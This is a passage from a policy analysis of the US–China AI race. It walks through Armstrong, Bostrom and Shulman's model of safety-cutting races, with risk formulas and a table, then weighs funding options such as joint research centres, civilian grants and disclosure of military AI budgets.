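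Governments have acted as though they share some interests. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes it as a channel for AI safety. Before the summit, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged a broad slowdown unlikely but thought the two leaders might cooperate on the worst dangers. Holding talks requires little of either country, so the agreement is only weak evidence that either would accept limits on what it builds. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) expected competition to continue despite the shared risk.

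### A model of a dangerous race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of why teams in a race might take risks that could hurt them all. It works as follows:

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
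3. A team's score is c − s, so safety costs speed. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works.

Enmity, written e, ranges from 0, where a team does not care who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. It is therefore similar to the weight that states put on a rival's gains.

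In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Suppose one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's victory, so it gains εse/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its AI would now be more dangerous in that case, which costs it ε/n. The team has no reason to change its safety further when the gain and the cost are equal:

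s = µ/(en)

The risk of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), unless µ is at least en, in which case teams choose complete safety. With two teams (n = 2), complete enmity (e = 1) and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the risk is 50 percent.

If teams know only their own capability, c, each chooses a safety level of s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risks. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins. It chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the next team divided by e, again up to 1, because at that level the runner-up has no incentive to take more risks to catch up.

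The table gives the risk of disaster from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas when µ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In these cases, risk rises with both enmity and the number of teams. But extra teams can reduce risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled. More surprisingly, risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team has less reason to gamble if it doesn't know it is weak, and less reason to hurry if it doesn't know a rival is close behind.

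The race also leaves every team worse off than an agreement would. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends the model, gives a formula for each team's expected payoff. With five teams, complete enmity and no information, each team has a one-in-five chance of winning and the winner's AI has a one-in-five chance of working, so the expected payoff is 0.04. If all five chose complete safety despite their enmity, each would still have a one-in-five chance of winning, but the expected payoff would be 0.2, five times as high.

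Nobody knows the real values of µ or e, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that teams choose their level of safety only once, that there is a single winner, and that safety always slows development. Real developers can change course after a near miss, and customers may avoid unsafe products.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that weaker competitors take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to their opponents' earlier choices, and their attitudes to risk alone did not explain their behaviour. An idealised game lacks the lawyers, investors and safety teams that might restrain a company, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

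Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a related problem in which companies choose how fast to develop AI. In the model, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule on how much computing they devote to making AI more capable would lengthen this to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. One company that slowed down alone would achieve much less. The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions taken from a scenario, so the result shows how much a common rule could matter if racing were that dangerous.

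It is also uncertain whether these models should treat states as the competitors. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the race to human-level AI is mainly between American companies. If that is right, a treaty with China would leave most of the race unaffected, and a rule for US companies would affect more of it.

### What funding could change in the model

Funding could most easily change how much safety precautions slow developers. If public research produced precautions that halved this slowdown, and every team could use them, the formula would become s = µ/(0.5en). With five teams, complete enmity and no information, the risk would fall from 80 to 60 percent. Armstrong and colleagues similarly suggest directing research towards kinds of AI in which taking risks brings little advantage.

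A funder could also reduce the number of teams by paying for mergers or joint projects. Going from five teams to two in the same case would cut the risk from 80 to 50 percent. The number of teams is hard to control in practice. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects to develop artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these projects have no realistic chance of winning, though, so a merger of the few leaders could matter even if dozens of small projects continued.

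Enmity is harder to reduce with funding than the cost of safety is, but joint work could help build trust, and military contracts could erode it. In the five-team case, halving enmity reduces the risk from 80 to 60 percent, as much as halving the cost of safety does.

The source of funding also affects what teams know about one another, because classified projects stay secret while universities publish most of their research. Publishing a discovery is different from announcing who is ahead, so Armstrong and colleagues' results do not necessarily favour secrecy. In Gan's model, companies that immediately publish everything they learn slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule, because none can get ahead of the others. Gan notes that in practice companies publish late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

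### Joint civilian research centres

Some researchers have proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the European laboratory where many countries share the cost of particle physics. Such a centre could combine competing teams and give each country a stake in the others' success. Its members could also divide the benefits evenly, which would ease the problem of relative gains.

The main objection to an international centre is that members could use what they learned there in secret military projects at home, and might also keep their best researchers for those projects. The centre would then add a competitor instead of replacing existing ones. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, going from five teams to six raises the risk from 80 to 83 percent under complete enmity and no information. Hendrycks and colleagues also observe that policymakers have shown less interest in an international centre than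 in a national project.

A centre that worked only on safety would be easier to justify. The US would benefit if Chinese developers were less likely to lose control of their AI, so it can gain from a rival's progress in this area. The centre also would not need to compete with companies to build the largest models, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. But safety research can help armed forces too, since weapons that reliably follow orders are more effective. The centre would have to choose topics such as testing for loss of control, where the shared benefit is large compared with the military one.

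### More civilian public funding

Governments could instead spend more on civilian AI research at home. If civilian agencies had doubled the $1.45 billion they spent on university computing research in 2024, the Pentagon's share of federal funding for that research would have fallen from 44 to 28 percent without a cut in military research. The extra $1.45 billion would have been about 0.4 percent of what Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent on buildings and equipment in 2025.

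More civilian money would give academics more choice over whom to work for and what to study. But it would probably do little to reassure China, because a better model from a university can be as useful to the Pentagon as one from a military laboratory. A country might also support civilian AI in order to beat its rivals. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes a similar problem in diplomacy, where governments say they support responsible AI but put off real limits because each wants to lead.

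How funding affects rivalry depends on what it pays for. Grants for open work on safety or disease and subsidies for national AI companies both count as civilian spending, but the grants would help other countries as well, while the subsidies would mostly strengthen one side. If the aim is to make AI competition less zero-sum, the conditions attached to a grant matter more than which agency pays it.

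### Disclosure of military AI budgets

Publishing military AI budgets would make it harder for governments and companies to exaggerate a rival's effort. A useful disclosure would list research, purchases and use separately, and report money legally committed rather than requested. States could publish these totals without revealing what individual weapons can do.

Governments could still lie about their budgets, and a rival would have no simple way to check. Honest figures might also do harm by showing a country that it had fallen behind, given how lagging participants behaved in the race experiment. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, however, the risk falls from 56 to 42 percent when two moderately hostile teams that already know their own strength also learn each other's. It does not fall under complete enmity. Knowing a rival's budget reveals much less than knowing its capability, so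 either effect would probably be small.

Disclosure would also leave out the military value of civilian AI, which is harder for rivals to judge and may worry them more than the military budget. Inspections of large data centres would reduce that uncertainty more, but they would be far more intrusive, and companies would want proof that inspectors could not steal their models.
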